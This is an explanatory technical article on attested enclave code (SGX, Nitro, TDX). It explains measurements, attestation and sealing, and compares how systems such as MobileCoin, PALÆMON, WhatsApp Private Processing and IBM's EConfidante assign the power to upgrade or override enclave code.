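# Override and upgrade policies written in advance into attested enclave code

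## Enclaves, code measurements and attestation

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a program or a whole virtual machine whose memory the processor shields from the machine's owner and operating system. On an ordinary computer the administrator can read and alter everything that runs, so a customer who sends data to a rented server must trust the operator, meaning whoever runs the machines. With an enclave, the processor keeps the operator out of the protected memory and can issue a signed statement of exactly which code is running there. Outsiders can check that statement before they hand over a password, a signing key or medical records.

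This arrangement makes enclaves difficult to repair, because the hardware gives any changed program a different identity, whether the change is a bug fix or malicious. Designers who want to be able to fix or overrule an enclave therefore write the means into it beforehand. An upgrade policy is the rule that decides which new code may take over an enclave's secrets and role. An override path is code, or a rule, that lets named parties do something the system otherwise forbids, such as freezing an account or releasing a key.

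### What the processor protects and what the operator keeps

Intel introduced Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a set of processor instructions for building enclaves, with its sixth-generation Core chips. Its developer's manual documents each instruction (Intel, 2023). An SGX enclave occupies a region inside an ordinary application. Its contents are stored in 4 KB pages in a reserved part of memory, and the processor checks on every access that the page belongs to the enclave now executing. All other software, including the operating system, fails this check. Where the reserved area lies in the computer's ordinary memory chips, an encryption engine also protects the contents.

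The enclave's initial code is not secret, because the operating system loads it from unprotected memory, where anyone with access to the machine can read it. Secrets must be sent to the enclave after it is running and has proved its identity, or the enclave must generate them itself.

The operator still controls much of an enclave's operation. The operating system decides when enclave pages move in and out of the reserved memory, though the processor encrypts them on the way out and records a version number so that the system cannot put back an altered or stale copy. The operating system can also interrupt the enclave at any moment, and the enclave continues only when outside software executes the instruction that resumes it. Removing every page destroys the running enclave, and the operating system can do that too. The operator can also cut the power or disconnect the network. The operator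 usually controls the clock as well. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force reference document, that in many of today's enclaves the only clock is outside, where the enclave cannot trust it. A rule such as "wait seven days, then act" therefore needs a source of time that the operator cannot forge.

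An enclave therefore doesn't need a built-in stop function for its operator. The powers that must be written in advance are those to move the enclave's secrets, release them or make them available to corrected code.

### Building a measurement page by page

The identity of an enclave is its measurement, a cryptographic hash of the code and initial data that the machine loads into it. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short number of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same number. SGX stores the measurement in a register called MRENCLAVE, which holds a 256-bit value from the standard function SHA-256. Four instructions produce it:

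1. ECREATE reserves a range of addresses for the enclave and starts the hash. The first record contains the enclave's size and the size of the area that will hold its state during interruptions.
2. EADD copies one 4 KB page into the enclave and adds a 64-byte record to the hash, with the page's position, its type and its permissions to read, write or execute.
3. EEXTEND adds the page's actual contents, 256 bytes at a time, each chunk behind a 64-byte header that gives its position. Sixteen executions cover one page.
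4. EINIT closes the hash and fixes the value. Until then the processor runs none of the enclave's code; afterwards EADD and EEXTEND fail.

Written out, with $C$ for the record of creation, $A_i$ for the record of page $i$, $X_{i,j}$ for the header and contents of its $j$-th chunk, and $\|$ for placing one string after another:

$$\text{MRENCLAVE} = \text{SHA-256}\big(C \,\|\, A_1 \,\|\, X_{1,1} \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, X_{1,16} \,\|\, A_2 \,\|\, X_{2,1} \,\|\, \cdots\big)$$

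A fully measured page of 4,096 bytes adds 5,184 bytes to the hash input. The hash function processes its input in sequence, so the result depends on the order of the pages as well as their positions, permissions and contents. The untrusted operating system loads the pages, and the operator can make it load something else, but the final hash will then be different.

MRENCLAVE describes an enclave only as it was at launch, and sometimes incompletely. The third step is optional, so a developer may leave a page's contents out of the hash. The hash then records only that the page exists and what permissions it has. Processors with the later SGX2 instructions can also add pages to a running enclave. These pages start filled with zeroes and never enter the hash. The enclave's own code determines whether it accepts them and what it writes to them.

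Other platforms apply the same idea to different units. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes Amazon Web Services (AWS) Nitro Enclaves as locked-down virtual machines comparable to SGX. AWS provides one hash for the whole image file, one for the Linux kernel and bootstrap code, and one for the application. AMD's SEV-SNP protects a whole virtual machine, and a separate security processor on the chip hashes the machine's initial memory into a "launch digest". Intel's TDX also protects whole virtual machines. It uses one register for the hash of the initial memory and further registers for what the machine loads afterwards.

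An outsider cannot tell from a measurement alone what source code it came from. Checking this requires a reproducible build, a process by which anyone can compile the published source code and obtain the same measurement. Ordinary compilation often produces different measurements from the same source, because compilers embed dates or file paths, or because two people have slightly different versions of a library, and a single differing byte in a measured page changes the hash. Without a reproducible build, outsiders have to take the publisher's word that the measurement matches the published code.

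### From challenge to acceptance

An attestation is a statement, signed with a key rooted in the hardware, that an enclave with a given measurement is running on a genuine processor. The relying party is the person or program that checks the statement before trusting the enclave. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer that has placed an encrypted machine-learning model on its customers' devices and wants to release the decryption key only to a protected environment that will not leak the model. An SGX enclave could serve as that environment.

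The manufacturer's server opens with a challenge, a fresh random number called a nonce. The enclave executes an instruction that makes the processor write a report, which contains the measurement, the enclave's attributes and a short field that the enclave fills as it likes. It puts the nonce there, hashed together with a public key that it has just generated. Only another enclave on the same machine can check this report, so a special enclave from Intel does so and then signs the contents with a key whose certificates lead back to Intel. The result, which Birkholz and colleagues call evidence, travels to the server, and the server passes it on to a verifier, a service that specialises in judging such evidence. (The two can be one program.)

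The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. It also checks the nonce, which shows that the processor signed after the challenge went out and that nobody is replaying an old statement. It then compares the measurement with reference values, which are the measurements that the people in charge have approved. Birkholz and colleagues allow this comparison to test for equality with one value, membership in a set, or a place within a range. The verifier also needs the attributes, because they show whether an SGX enclave is in debug mode, which lets outside software read its memory. On AWS Nitro, the measurements show whether an enclave is in debug mode, because a debug enclave's measurements are all zeroes.

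If every check passes, the verifier sends back a signed result. The server applies its own policy to the result, encrypts the model's key with the public key from the report, and sends the encrypted key. Only the enclave holds the matching private key, so the operator who relays the message cannot decrypt it.

Attestation depends on a root component and a list of approved measurements. The root component produces no evidence about itself. The verifier accepts it because the manufacturer vouches for it, and a successful attack on it defeats the whole procedure. The hardware proves which code is running, but whoever writes the policy decides which measurements to approve, and so which code may receive a secret. The owner can usually revise the policy later.

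### Sealing to the code or to its signer

An enclave loses its memory whenever it stops, so it must store any data it needs after a restart on a disk that the operator controls. It protects this data by sealing it, which means encrypting it with a key that the processor gives only to enclaves of a stated identity. The processor derives the key afresh at each request from secrets inside the chip and the identity of the requesting enclave. The same enclave on the same chip therefore gets the same key each time, and a sealed file cannot be decrypted on any other machine.

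SGX offers two notions of identity for this purpose. The first is MRENCLAVE, the exact code. The second is MRSIGNER, the SHA-256 hash of the public key with which the author signed the enclave. Every SGX enclave carries such a signature, and with it a product number and a security version number that the author assigns. In outline, with the lesser ingredients left out:

$$K_{\text{code}} = f(\text{chip secret},\ \text{MRENCLAVE})$$

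$$K_{\text{signer}} = f(\text{chip secret},\ \text{MRSIGNER},\ \text{product},\ \text{security version})$$

Only an enclave with an identical measurement can obtain $K_{\text{code}}$. Any enclave from the same signer, for the same product, can obtain $K_{\text{signer}}$ if its security version is at least as high as the one in the key. Security version 5 can therefore open what version 4 sealed, but version 4 cannot open what version 5 seals under its own number. An author who fixes a security hole raises the number so that the faulty release cannot open new data. Releases that differ only in features may share a number.

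Relying parties face the same choice when they verify an enclave remotely. They can approve particular measurements or anything that bears a certain signature. Nitro also supports the second option, through a measurement of the image's signing certificate. Trusting a signer makes updates far more convenient, but it also means trusting future code from whoever controls the signing key at the time.

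### A one-line repair

Suppose a company runs an enclave to hold customers' digital money. When it first started, the enclave generated a signing key that exists only inside it. It sealed the key to its exact code, with measurement $M_1$, so that not even the company could replace the program and take the funds. Customers' apps accept only $M_1$. Then someone notices that the enclave checks each transfer against the daily limit instead of the day's total. Changing one variable name would fix this bug, which lets a thief with a stolen password empty an account through a series of small transfers.

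The company compiles the corrected program. At least one 256-byte chunk has changed, so the new measurement $M_2$ does not resemble $M_1$. The company signs the new version and the processor starts it normally. But when the repaired enclave requests the code-based sealing key, it gets a different key from the one $M_1$ used, and the stored file does not decrypt. Intel warns that recovering earlier data after a new release "requires additional software support". In practice, the old version needs code that passes its data to the new one, and the old version here has none.

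The customers' apps also reject $M_2$. Its attestation is genuine, with a valid signature and a fresh nonce, but the measurement is not on their list. The same happens on Nitro, where AWS's key management service will not decrypt for an enclave whose measurements differ from the approved ones, according to Anjuna, a vendor of enclave software. The faulty version still opens the file and passes every check.

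If the company had sealed the key to MRSIGNER with security version 1, it could have released the repair as version 2 and kept using the key. It would have had to make that choice when the enclave first sealed the key, and the customers would have had to accept that the company could replace the program.

### Why emergency powers have to come first

The custody example is an instance of a general argument. Let $s$ be a secret and $M$ the measurement of the code that holds it. The premises are these:

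1. The only usable copies of $s$ are in the memory of an enclave with measurement $M$, or in storage under a key that only such an enclave can obtain.
2. The rules that govern access to $s$ admit measurement $M$ and no other, and nobody can amend them.
3. Code that behaves differently has a different measurement.
4. The code behind $M$ contains no function that passes $s$ to other code, or that uses $s$ in the way an emergency would require.
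5. The hardware enforces all this as its maker describes.

Suppose somebody wants a new power over $s$ after launch. Exercising it requires code that has access to $s$. If that code has measurement $M$, then by premise 3 it behaves as the original does, and by premise 4 it lacks the power. If it has any other measurement, then by premise 2 it cannot get the secret. These are the only two cases while premises 1 and 5 hold. Anyone who wants an emergency power over $s$ must therefore write it into the code before launch, or into the rules of access before they become fixed.

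The argument does not rule out destruction, since the operator can delete the sealed file at any time. It also fails if any of its premises is false, which happens fairly often in real systems.

The first premise is false whenever someone outside the enclave keeps a copy of the secret. The manufacturer with the machine-learning model still has its key, so after a bug fix it loses only the time needed to add the new measurement to its list and send the key again. The problem is worst for secrets that were generated inside the enclave, or that thousands of users deposited and cannot all supply again. When relying parties approve a new measurement, the repaired enclave can resume its role for future secrets, but their approval does not unlock what the old code sealed.

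Premise 3 fails if behaviour depends on something outside the hash. An enclave that reads its rules from a configuration file, or runs scripts that it receives after launch, can change a great deal while MRENCLAVE stays the same. Intel provides a separate 32-byte identifier, CONFIGID, with which the creator can indicate what extra content the enclave may accept. The ability to load that content must still be in the measured code from the beginning, so it is also a power written in advance. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, which covers ordinary cloud machines rather than Nitro Enclaves, describes a different kind of exception. AWS keeps two of the measurements at constant values so that it can update the early boot code safely, which means the platform's owner can change that code without changing those measurements.

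Premise 4 can turn out to be false without anyone intending it. A bug may let an attacker, or a desperate author, extract the secret from the running enclave. Ordinary functions may also serve in an emergency. In the custody example, customers who hear of the fault in time can use normal transfers, each below the limit, to move their money to a new enclave's address. Premise 5 fails when researchers find a flaw in the processor.

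The remaining premise, premise 2, is the one designers most often give up on purpose. A rule that admits any code from a given signer, or any measurement a named group has approved, keeps repair possible as long as the signer or group can act. It also gives them a power over the secret that no one would have under exact-code binding.

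## Where the power to change enclave code can sit

The power to change an enclave's code can belong to nobody, the holder of the signing key, the relying parties, an outside service that stores the secrets, or the people named by a rule in the code itself. The test is whose agreement, if anyone's, is enough to give a secret the enclave protects to new code that would misuse it. The operator must also start the new code, so the table assumes that the operator cooperates.

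| Where the power sits | Who can change the code | Who sees a change | What happens to existing secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Nobody, though anyone can start a different enclave | Every relying party, because its check fails | They stay with the old code |
| Signing key | Whoever controls the key | Only those who compare exact measurements | New code opens what the old code sealed to the signer |
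| Relying parties' lists | Each relying party, for its own secrets | Whoever maintains the list | They stay with the old code, unless relying parties have copies to send again |
| Outside key service | Whoever may edit the service's policy | Those who must approve the edit | The service releases them to the new code |
| Rule in the enclave's code | The people whom the rule names | Anyone can read the rule in advance if the source is public; its use may leave no public trace | The old code passes them on |

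### Code that nobody can change

*MAGE* (Chen and Zhang, 2020) describes a system that deliberately omits updates. It serves groups of enclaves that must verify one another without outside help, such as programs from developers who have no reason to trust each other. Each enclave needs the others' measurements in its own initial data. This seems impossible because enclave A cannot include B's measurement until B is final, and B cannot be final until it includes A's.

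MAGE solves this by using the fact that the processor computes a measurement in sequence. The developers hash each enclave's contents up to its last pages and stop there. They then fill the last pages of every enclave with the same list of these unfinished hashes. With $h_i$ for the unfinished hash of enclave $i$ and $A$ for the list:

$$A = h_1 \,\|\, h_2 \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, h_N, \qquad \text{MRENCLAVE}_j = \text{finish}(h_j,\ A)$$

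To recognise enclave $j$, another member takes $h_j$ from its own copy of $A$ and continues the hash over $A$ itself, which gives $j$'s measurement. One 4 KB page can hold entries for 85 enclaves, and each calculation took about 22 microseconds on Chen and Zhang's laptop.

A repair to one member changes its unfinished hash, which changes $A$ and so every measurement in the group. The developers have to rebuild all the enclaves. Chen and Zhang write that the lack of update support "is intended" because a new version may behave differently, so everyone who relied on the old one should inspect it again. The developers can start a new group whenever they agree on one, but the old enclaves cannot recognise the new ones or pass secrets to them.

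An enclave's secrets can move to another machine even if its code is fixed. *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (2018) describes a helper enclave on each machine that forwards another enclave's data when that enclave moves. The helper at the destination delivers the data only to an enclave with the same measurement as the original. An operator can therefore replace old hardware without gaining the power to change the code.

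### The holder of the signing key

A developer can give this power to the signing key without thinking about it, because the simplified sealing function in Intel's SGX development kit binds data to the signer by default (Intel, 2016). To bind the data to the exact code, the developer has to use a different function and set the policy explicitly. *Transparent Attested DNS for Confidential Computing Services* (2025) reports that most existing enclave applications check the enclave against a simple policy configured in the client, such as comparing the signer with a fixed key.

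With both in place, the signing key is enough to replace the code. The attestation still contains the exact measurement, so the change can be detected, but a client that checks only the signer will miss it.

In the MobileCoin cryptocurrency network, each server's enclave rejects any peer whose measurement differs from its own. MobileCoin's *Upgrading the Enclave*, a guide for people who run these servers, explains why checking only the signer, the product number and the security version would not be enough. With only those checks, "key holders could be forced to sign malicious enclaves", which any existing member could connect to the network and which could leak all the user traffic they received. This could happen even if the key holders were honest, because someone else could gain the use of their key through a threat, a court order or theft.

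MobileCoin still has a signing key, but the server operators can veto a change to the enclave code. One committee of the MobileCoin Foundation issues a new enclave and another group signs it. After a trial on a test network, the operators agree on a "flag day" for the switch. On that day they refuse new connections, check that no transactions are arriving and that all servers have reached the same point in the ledger, and stop every server. They copy the databases, restart with the new enclave and test some payments before they let users back in. Old and new enclaves reject each other, so the operators cannot replace the servers gradually, and their veto therefore means an outage at every change to the enclave.

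### Relying parties and their lists

A service with thousands of near-identical instances usually cannot stop them all at once. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Upgrade Governance* (2025), guidance from an industry group, therefore recommends that verifiers temporarily accept two versions. If the list of approved measurements contains only $M_1$, its maintainers add $M_2$ before the first new instance starts. They remove $M_1$ after the rollout succeeds, or remove $M_2$ and return to the old version if it fails. Replacing $M_1$ with $M_2$ in a single step would cause instances still waiting for the upgrade to fail verification.

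During the overlap, relying parties will send secrets to either version. If $M_2$ fixes a security hole, a dishonest operator can therefore keep $M_1$ running and direct traffic to it until $M_1$ is removed from the list. The Consortium does not set a length for the overlap, but it notes that an organisation's own rules may impose a tight deadline for serious vulnerabilities.

*Keys in the Clouds* (2018), about a service that stores users' cryptographic keys in an enclave, proposes letting each user decide whether keys already sealed by the old version move to a new one. A user who has checked the new enclave sends the old one her password and the new enclave's measurement. The old enclave requests an attestation from the new one and transfers her keys if the measurements match. This is meant to stop a malicious or coerced operator from secretly upgrading to code that leaks the keys. A user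 who refuses protects only her own keys, and the keys of users who never respond stay in the old enclave. Signal's key recovery service also has its clients lead the move to new enclaves.

### A key service outside the enclave

An enclave can request its long-term secrets at every start from a service that checks its attestation and consults a policy, so it need not store them itself. *Trust Management as a Service* (Gregor, Ozga and colleagues, 2020) presents such a service, PALÆMON, which itself runs in an SGX enclave. One of its first users was a company whose machine-learning program ran on a customer's training data. The company had to be able to update the program, although it was not allowed to see the data and the customer was not allowed to see the program.

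A PALÆMON policy lists the measurements an application may have, the machines it may run on, and the secrets it may receive. It also contains a hash of the application's files. When the application starts, it sends PALÆMON its attestation and the name of its policy. PALÆMON checks that the attestation belongs to this connection and that the policy allows the measurement and the machine, then sends the secrets. An update is an edit to the policy that adds the new measurement and file hash. The secrets survive the change because they never depended on the application's sealing key.

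Whoever can edit the policy controls the code. PALÆMON therefore lets a policy name a board of $n$ stakeholders and set how many of them must approve a change. If at most $f$ of them are malicious or careless at any one time, any $f+1$ approvals include at least one from a member who is neither. On a board of five with $f = 2$, three approvals are enough, though even a reliable member may overlook something. Gregor and colleagues add that boards typically require everyone's consent, and that a policy can give individual members a veto.

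The policy contains a certificate and a web address for each board member's approval service. When a client wants to create, read, change or delete a policy, PALÆMON contacts each service, verifies its certificate and, over an encrypted connection, asks it to approve or reject the request. For an existing policy, the client must also present the certificate that PALÆMON stored when the client created it. The approval service may pass the request to a person, who should log in with two factors, one of them biometric. The service may also be a program that analyses source code, or belong to an organisation that validates software for its clients.

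A policy can also let an outsider withdraw code but not introduce any. For example, the maintainer of a Python interpreter can publish a list of versions it considers safe, and other policies can import that list. An application then runs only with versions that both its own policy and the maintainer's list allow. If the maintainer finds a vulnerability and removes a version, every importing policy stops accepting it, with no further vote.

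Clients recognise a genuine instance of PALÆMON itself by a short-lived certificate from a certification authority, which also runs in an enclave. The authority's program contains the list of acceptable PALÆMON measurements, so a new version of PALÆMON requires a new version of the authority, with a new measurement. A board approves that change by the same procedure as for an application. Clients who do not trust this board can ignore the authority and check PALÆMON's measurement themselves.

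PALÆMON encrypts its database with a key that it seals to disk, and Gregor and colleagues write that only PALÆMON instances on the same machine can read it. They do not specify whether the key is sealed to PALÆMON's exact code or to its signer. If it is sealed to the signer, whoever holds PALÆMON's signing key could bypass the board. If it is sealed to the exact code, every update depends on a transfer function in the old version.

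*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) suggests a two-party form of this arrangement for AI services in which one side owns a model and the other owns a private add-on to it. Each side would separately approve a description of each new version, and a new instance would receive the key only after passing attestation. The proposal is untested. Its main difficulty is the period when two versions run side by side, because every request has to reach a model and a policy that the relevant parties have approved.

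### A rule inside the enclave's code

The old enclave can control which code succeeds it if its program contains a transfer function, which the custody company's enclave lacked, and a condition for using it. *It Takes Two to #MeToo* (2018), for example, requires a sufficient number of special approvals. A group also approves the successor in Secret Network, a blockchain, and in the Confidential Consortium Framework, a system for running replicated services in enclaves.

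Users who have the source and a reproducible build can read an upgrade rule written into enclave code before they deposit anything, and find out who could move what they deposit. With a key service, they would have to inspect a policy that its editors can revise later. However, the people named in the enclave's rule can use it to approve a successor with a different rule, or none, so the original rule binds them only until the first upgrade.

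### A policy file outside the measurement

Some designs appear to fix the upgrade rule in the code but leave the power to change the code with the operator alone. Suppose the custody company from the earlier example had included a function in $M_1$ that transfers the customers' signing key to any enclave whose measurement appears in a file called successors.txt. The file is on the operator's disk, and the measurement of $M_1$ does not cover its contents. The operator can add any measurement it chooses, and $M_1$ will transfer the key to the matching enclave. Only the operator's agreement is needed, and customers have no way of seeing the transfer because $M_1$'s attestation is the same before and after.

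Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports a real example of such a case in a service built by Meta, WhatsApp's parent company, which summarises users' messages with an AI model inside protected virtual machines. The machines loaded configuration files after the processor had taken the measurement, and these files could set environment variables, which are named values that programs read when they start. One of these variables, LD_PRELOAD, makes a Linux program load an extra code library. A malicious insider could have used it to run code that recorded every message, while users' phones still accepted the attestation. The auditors also found that the machines accepted unmeasured tables describing the computer's hardware. The host could have used false tables to invent a device with access to protected memory.

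Meta fixed both faults before launch. It restricted the environment variables to harmless characters and blocked the dangerous names. It also wrote a new boot program for the hardware tables, so that any tampering with them now changes the measurement. Trail of Bits concludes that an enclave's developers must either measure each piece of data or treat it as potentially hostile.

Developers have to either include a file that lists permitted successors in the attested identity or make the enclave require signatures on it from named people, who then hold the power to change the enclave's code. Checking that the file contains only harmless characters is not enough, because good and bad measurements are both strings of the same length. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) lists a type of protected container whose attestation report includes a separate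 hash of the start-up data, which contains the policy. This helps only relying parties who check that hash. PALÆMON's designers avoided the problem by giving the service no configuration settings that affect the safety of its clients' data.

### Lists that the vendor updates

The other difficult case is when clients check exact measurements but download the list of acceptable ones from the vendor. The vendor alone then decides which code the clients accept, although that decision nominally belongs to the relying parties. Suppose $M_1$ seals to its exact code, contains no transfer function and never reveals what users send it. The vendor can still write another program, with measurement $M_X$, that copies everything it receives to the vendor. The vendor adds $M_X$ to the list, users' apps install the new list automatically, and the vendor directs their next connections to $M_X$. The attestation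 is genuine and $M_X$ is on the list, so the apps send their data.

This gives the vendor the power that $M_1$'s code withheld from it, except that it still cannot read what $M_1$ sealed earlier. That limit matters a lot for a service that stores deposited secrets, unless the apps also resend old secrets to each newly approved enclave, but it matters very little for an AI service that keeps nothing between sessions, because users send their private data again with every request. If the list is part of the app, the vendor must first release a new version of the app, which users or researchers at least have a chance to inspect.

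WhatsApp's service has this structure, with a public record added. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, revised October 2026), the app contains the public key of a log provider, currently the internet company Cloudflare, rather than a fixed measurement of the service's code. Meta submits the hash of each new program to Cloudflare, which adds it to an append-only list and signs it. The app accepts any program with such a signature if it belongs to the right category, has not expired and is not on a list of withdrawn versions. The signature confirms that Cloudflare recorded the program, but the procedure Meta describes does not have Cloudflare review what the program does.

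This makes repair easy. Meta releases new base images every week, and old ones expire within weeks. It publishes the list of withdrawn versions every three hours, and each signature on that list is valid for 24 hours, so an operator who holds back the newest list can keep a withdrawn version in use for at most about a day. Meta can also introduce harmful code by the same route, but this leaves an entry in the log. Meta claims only that an attempt to weaken the guarantee must either fail or become "publicly discoverable".

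How much the log protects users depends on who reads it and when. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) points out that detecting an attack on a log requires parties other than its operator, such as readers who compare what they see or independent witnesses. Meta's log is a simple list, not a Merkle tree, the hash structure such logs typically use to expose later changes to old entries. Researchers can obtain the programs, sometimes after a delay of up to about 90 days, but the models and their standing instructions remain private.

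Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which runs AI requests from iPhones and Macs on Apple's servers, is similar. A device sends data only to servers whose measurements match a release in a public log, and Apple signs all the code. Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of its entry in the log, so a harmful release could process requests for up to three months before outsiders could inspect it. Apple also designed the system so that nobody can steer a particular user to a particular server. An attacker would therefore have to compromise the service broadly, which makes discovery more likely. These measures may well deter a company with a reputation to lose. They do less against the danger MobileCoin warned about, because a person who forces a company to release bad code may not care if the public finds out later.

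The relying parties keep the decision only if someone other than the vendor can refuse a new measurement before clients use it. MobileCoin's server operators can do this, and the users in *Keys in the Clouds* could too. Apache Teaclave, an open-source platform that Chen and Zhang mention, gives this power to outside auditors. Its enclaves contain the auditors' public keys and accept only code the auditors have signed, so the vendor needs their agreement for every release, including urgent repairs.

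## Writing an upgrade override into the first version of the code

EConfidante is a design for a service in which a harassment complaint stays sealed until somebody else complains about the same person. Danny Harnik, Paula Ta-Shma and Eliad Tsfadia of IBM describe it in *It Takes Two to #MeToo*. Their main promise is that nobody can read an unmatched complaint, even if every administrator is corrupt. They also propose an override that could move the complaints to different code, which puts that promise at risk.

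### One key shared by identical enclaves

Services of this kind already existed in 2018, but their administrators could read the complaints, so a hacker, a dishonest employee or a court order could expose them. EConfidante instead runs several enclaves, called agents, that share one secret key. A complainant's software checks an agent's attestation and sends it the complaint over an encrypted channel. The agent encrypts the complaint again under the shared key and writes it to a ledger that the administrators keep jointly. About once a day, an agent decrypts the new complaints inside its enclave and looks for two people who have named the same person. It then sends the authorities an encrypted message of fixed length, so an observer cannot tell whether it found a match.

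The developers put the public keys of $n$ administrators into the program before compiling it. These keys are part of the measured code, so nobody can change the list of administrators without changing the measurement. An agent works only while it holds unexpired leases from at least $k$ administrators. A lease is a signed record that names the agent, its role and an expiry time, for example one day later. The agent's name is the hash of a public key it generates at startup. One agent receives leases that make it the leader and generates the shared key. The others get the key from an agent that already has it.

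The leases prevent a single administrator from running a "shadow agent", a genuine copy outside the main group, to test names against the complaints unnoticed. Before renewing a lease, an administrator's software checks the agent's signed log for errors and missing hourly entries. The administrators can start an agent with $k$ leases and stop one by withholding renewals, but neither lets them read the shared key.

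When a new agent requests the key, the two agents exchange their public keys, attestation reports and leases. Each then checks that:

- at least $k$ valid leases name the other agent's public key;
- Intel's signature on the other agent's report is valid;
- the report contains the hash of that same public key;
- the measurement in the report equals its own.

If everything matches, the agents derive a common encryption key, which the holder uses to encrypt the shared key before sending it. Harnik and colleagues write that this is the only way the shared key passes to another entity. A program with a different measurement does not receive the shared key, even if it has leases from all $n$ administrators.

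### Special leases for different code

This check also blocks every repair. In Appendix B.2, Harnik and colleagues concede that even such a simple service will very likely need bug fixes or new features. They propose an override in the initial code that lets an enclave with a different measurement receive the shared key if it presents enough "special leases". Such upgrades should be very rare and require consent from people beyond the regular administrators, such as high-ranking managers. The developers must compile the criteria for an override into the first version.

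The appendix does not specify the format of a special lease or how many an upgrade needs. The prototype has about 1,700 lines of enclave code, and the paper's breakdown of the main modules lists none for upgrades.

The override controls the shared key only if the agents seal it to their exact code. Each agent seals the key to disk so that it can recover after a restart, but the paper does not specify whether it seals to the exact code or to the signer. If it seals to the signer, the default in Intel's development kit, whoever holds the signing key could write a program that unseals the shared key on the same machine without any special lease.

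### The rule as pseudo-code

A fuller version of the rule could look like this:

```
Compiled into the first version:
    ADMIN_KEYS, k       regular administrators and their threshold
    SPECIAL_KEYS, K     special signers and their threshold
    MY_VERSION          version number of this program

release_key(report, leases, approval):
    if report is not a genuine attestation:            refuse
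    if fewer than k administrators signed leases
       for the public key in report:                   refuse

    m_new = measurement in report

    if m_new == my own measurement:
        send the shared key, encrypted for that enclave

    else if approval.measurement == m_new
        and approval.version > MY_VERSION
        and trusted_time() < approval.expiry
        and at least K different special signers have
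            signed measurement, version and expiry together:
        send the shared key, encrypted for that enclave

    else: refuse
```

| Part of the rule | What it prevents | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine attestation tied to a public key | An ordinary program, or the operator in the middle, obtaining the key | EConfidante |
| Regular leases | One administrator starting an extra agent unnoticed | EConfidante |
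| Same measurement | Altered code receiving the key without special approval | EConfidante |
| Special signatures | The regular administrators replacing the code by themselves | EConfidante, Appendix B.2 |
| Measurement in the approval | Someone using signatures for one program to admit another | Addition |
| Version number | Someone using an old approval to send the key back to a release with a known fault | Addition |
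| Expiry date | An unused approval remaining valid for years | Addition |

EConfidante's ordinary leases name a running agent instead of a measurement. If special leases had the same format, signers would have to look up the agent's attestation to see what code they were approving, and sign again for each agent. An approval that names the measurement can cover every machine, and anyone can later compare it with the published source.

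The signers must also check that the new program contains the version number they are approving. If they approve a program as version 5 but its code contains the number 2, it will later accept an old approval for version 3.

The expiry date needs a clock that the operator cannot set. EConfidante used a time service that Intel supplied alongside SGX, but some server processors already lacked this service in 2018. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) notes that SGX lost this function altogether in 2020. One substitute is for the old enclave to generate a random number for each upgrade, which the signers include in their approval. The approval then works only for that enclave and that attempt, but the signers have to respond while the enclave is waiting.

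Working systems use similar rules. QuorumOS, which runs applications in AWS Nitro Enclaves, describes every enclave in a file called a manifest, which members of a "manifest set" may approve. QuorumOS's *qos_core 0.7.0* documents how an old enclave passes its key to a new one. The old enclave checks that $K$ members approved the new manifest, that the measurements in it match a recent attestation, and that both manifests name the same key, manifest set and service. The new manifest's number must be at least as high as the old one's, and if the numbers are equal, the manifests must be identical. The old enclave also checks a measurement of the host machine's AWS role, so that an outsider who runs an identical enclave on another account cannot obtain the key. The software does not make the approvers raise the number when they change a manifest, so they must do this correctly themselves.

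Oasis, a blockchain platform, uses a rule with two branches like those in the pseudo-code. An enclave that manages keys may always copy the master secret to another instance of itself. It copies the secret to an enclave with a different measurement only if that measurement is on a list signed by a threshold of authorised keys. According to Oasis' *Key Manager*, the developers hard-code the threshold and the keys in the enclave. Oasis also publishes the policy, so outsiders can see which enclave measurements are allowed to receive the secret.

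Developers can also begin with a looser rule and tighten it later. *Migrating from MRSIGNER to MRENCLAVE sealing* explains that SCRT Labs, which develops the Secret Network blockchain, sealed the network's secret seed to its own signing key in 2020, mainly to allow upgrades. It later moved to sealing by measurement, which was possible because new code signed with that key could still access the seed. *Secret Network v 1.18* reports that a transfer from one measurement to another and a separate emergency upgrade both succeeded on a test network. However, even after the rule is tightened, signed code on the same machine can still open old copies of the sealed file.

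### What the override costs

Harnik and colleagues claim that an adversary who corrupts every administrator cannot tell a real complaint from a random one. This assumes that SGX is secure, that the program works as intended, and, according to a footnote, that upgrading the code requires "additional permissions". If the regular administrators could issue all the special leases, they could approve a program that prints every complaint.

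Let $A$ be the set of administrators, $S$ the set of special signers and $K$ the number of special signatures that an upgrade needs. The claim can hold only if

$$|A \cap S| < K$$

Suppose the special signers are five administrators and three managers. With $K = 5$, the administrators can replace the code alone, but with $K = 6$, they need at least one manager. The promise then holds even if all the administrators are corrupt, provided that no manager joins them. A larger $K$ also increases the risk that too few signers will be available to replace the code.

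The paper's introduction says that "even a fully malicious management cannot retrieve the secret key" without breaking SGX. By management the authors mean the people who run the cluster. But if the extra signers are senior managers of the same organisation, as the appendix suggests, the organisation as a whole can retrieve the key. This matters because the paper presents court orders as one of the dangers of existing services. A court that could not previously obtain an unmatched complaint could now order the administrators and managers to approve a program that reveals it. Signers from outside the organisation, such as a victims' association, would make this harder, though a court may be able to reach them too. (Whether such a rule amounts to a backdoor depends on more than who can use it.)

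Without the override, the secrecy claim does not depend on the signers, but any fault remains for as long as the service runs. For example, if a bug made agents miss matches when complainants spelled a name differently, the old complaints would remain encrypted under a key that only the faulty program could use. New complainants could use a corrected service, but it could not compare their complaints with the old ones.

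### Why replacing the code includes every other power

An approved successor does not have to keep any of the old program's limits. EConfidante's agents never output an unmatched complaint because their code contains no instruction to do so. Once a different program has the shared key, that restriction no longer applies to the complaints in the ledger. This successor problem affects any rule that lets people approve arbitrary new code.

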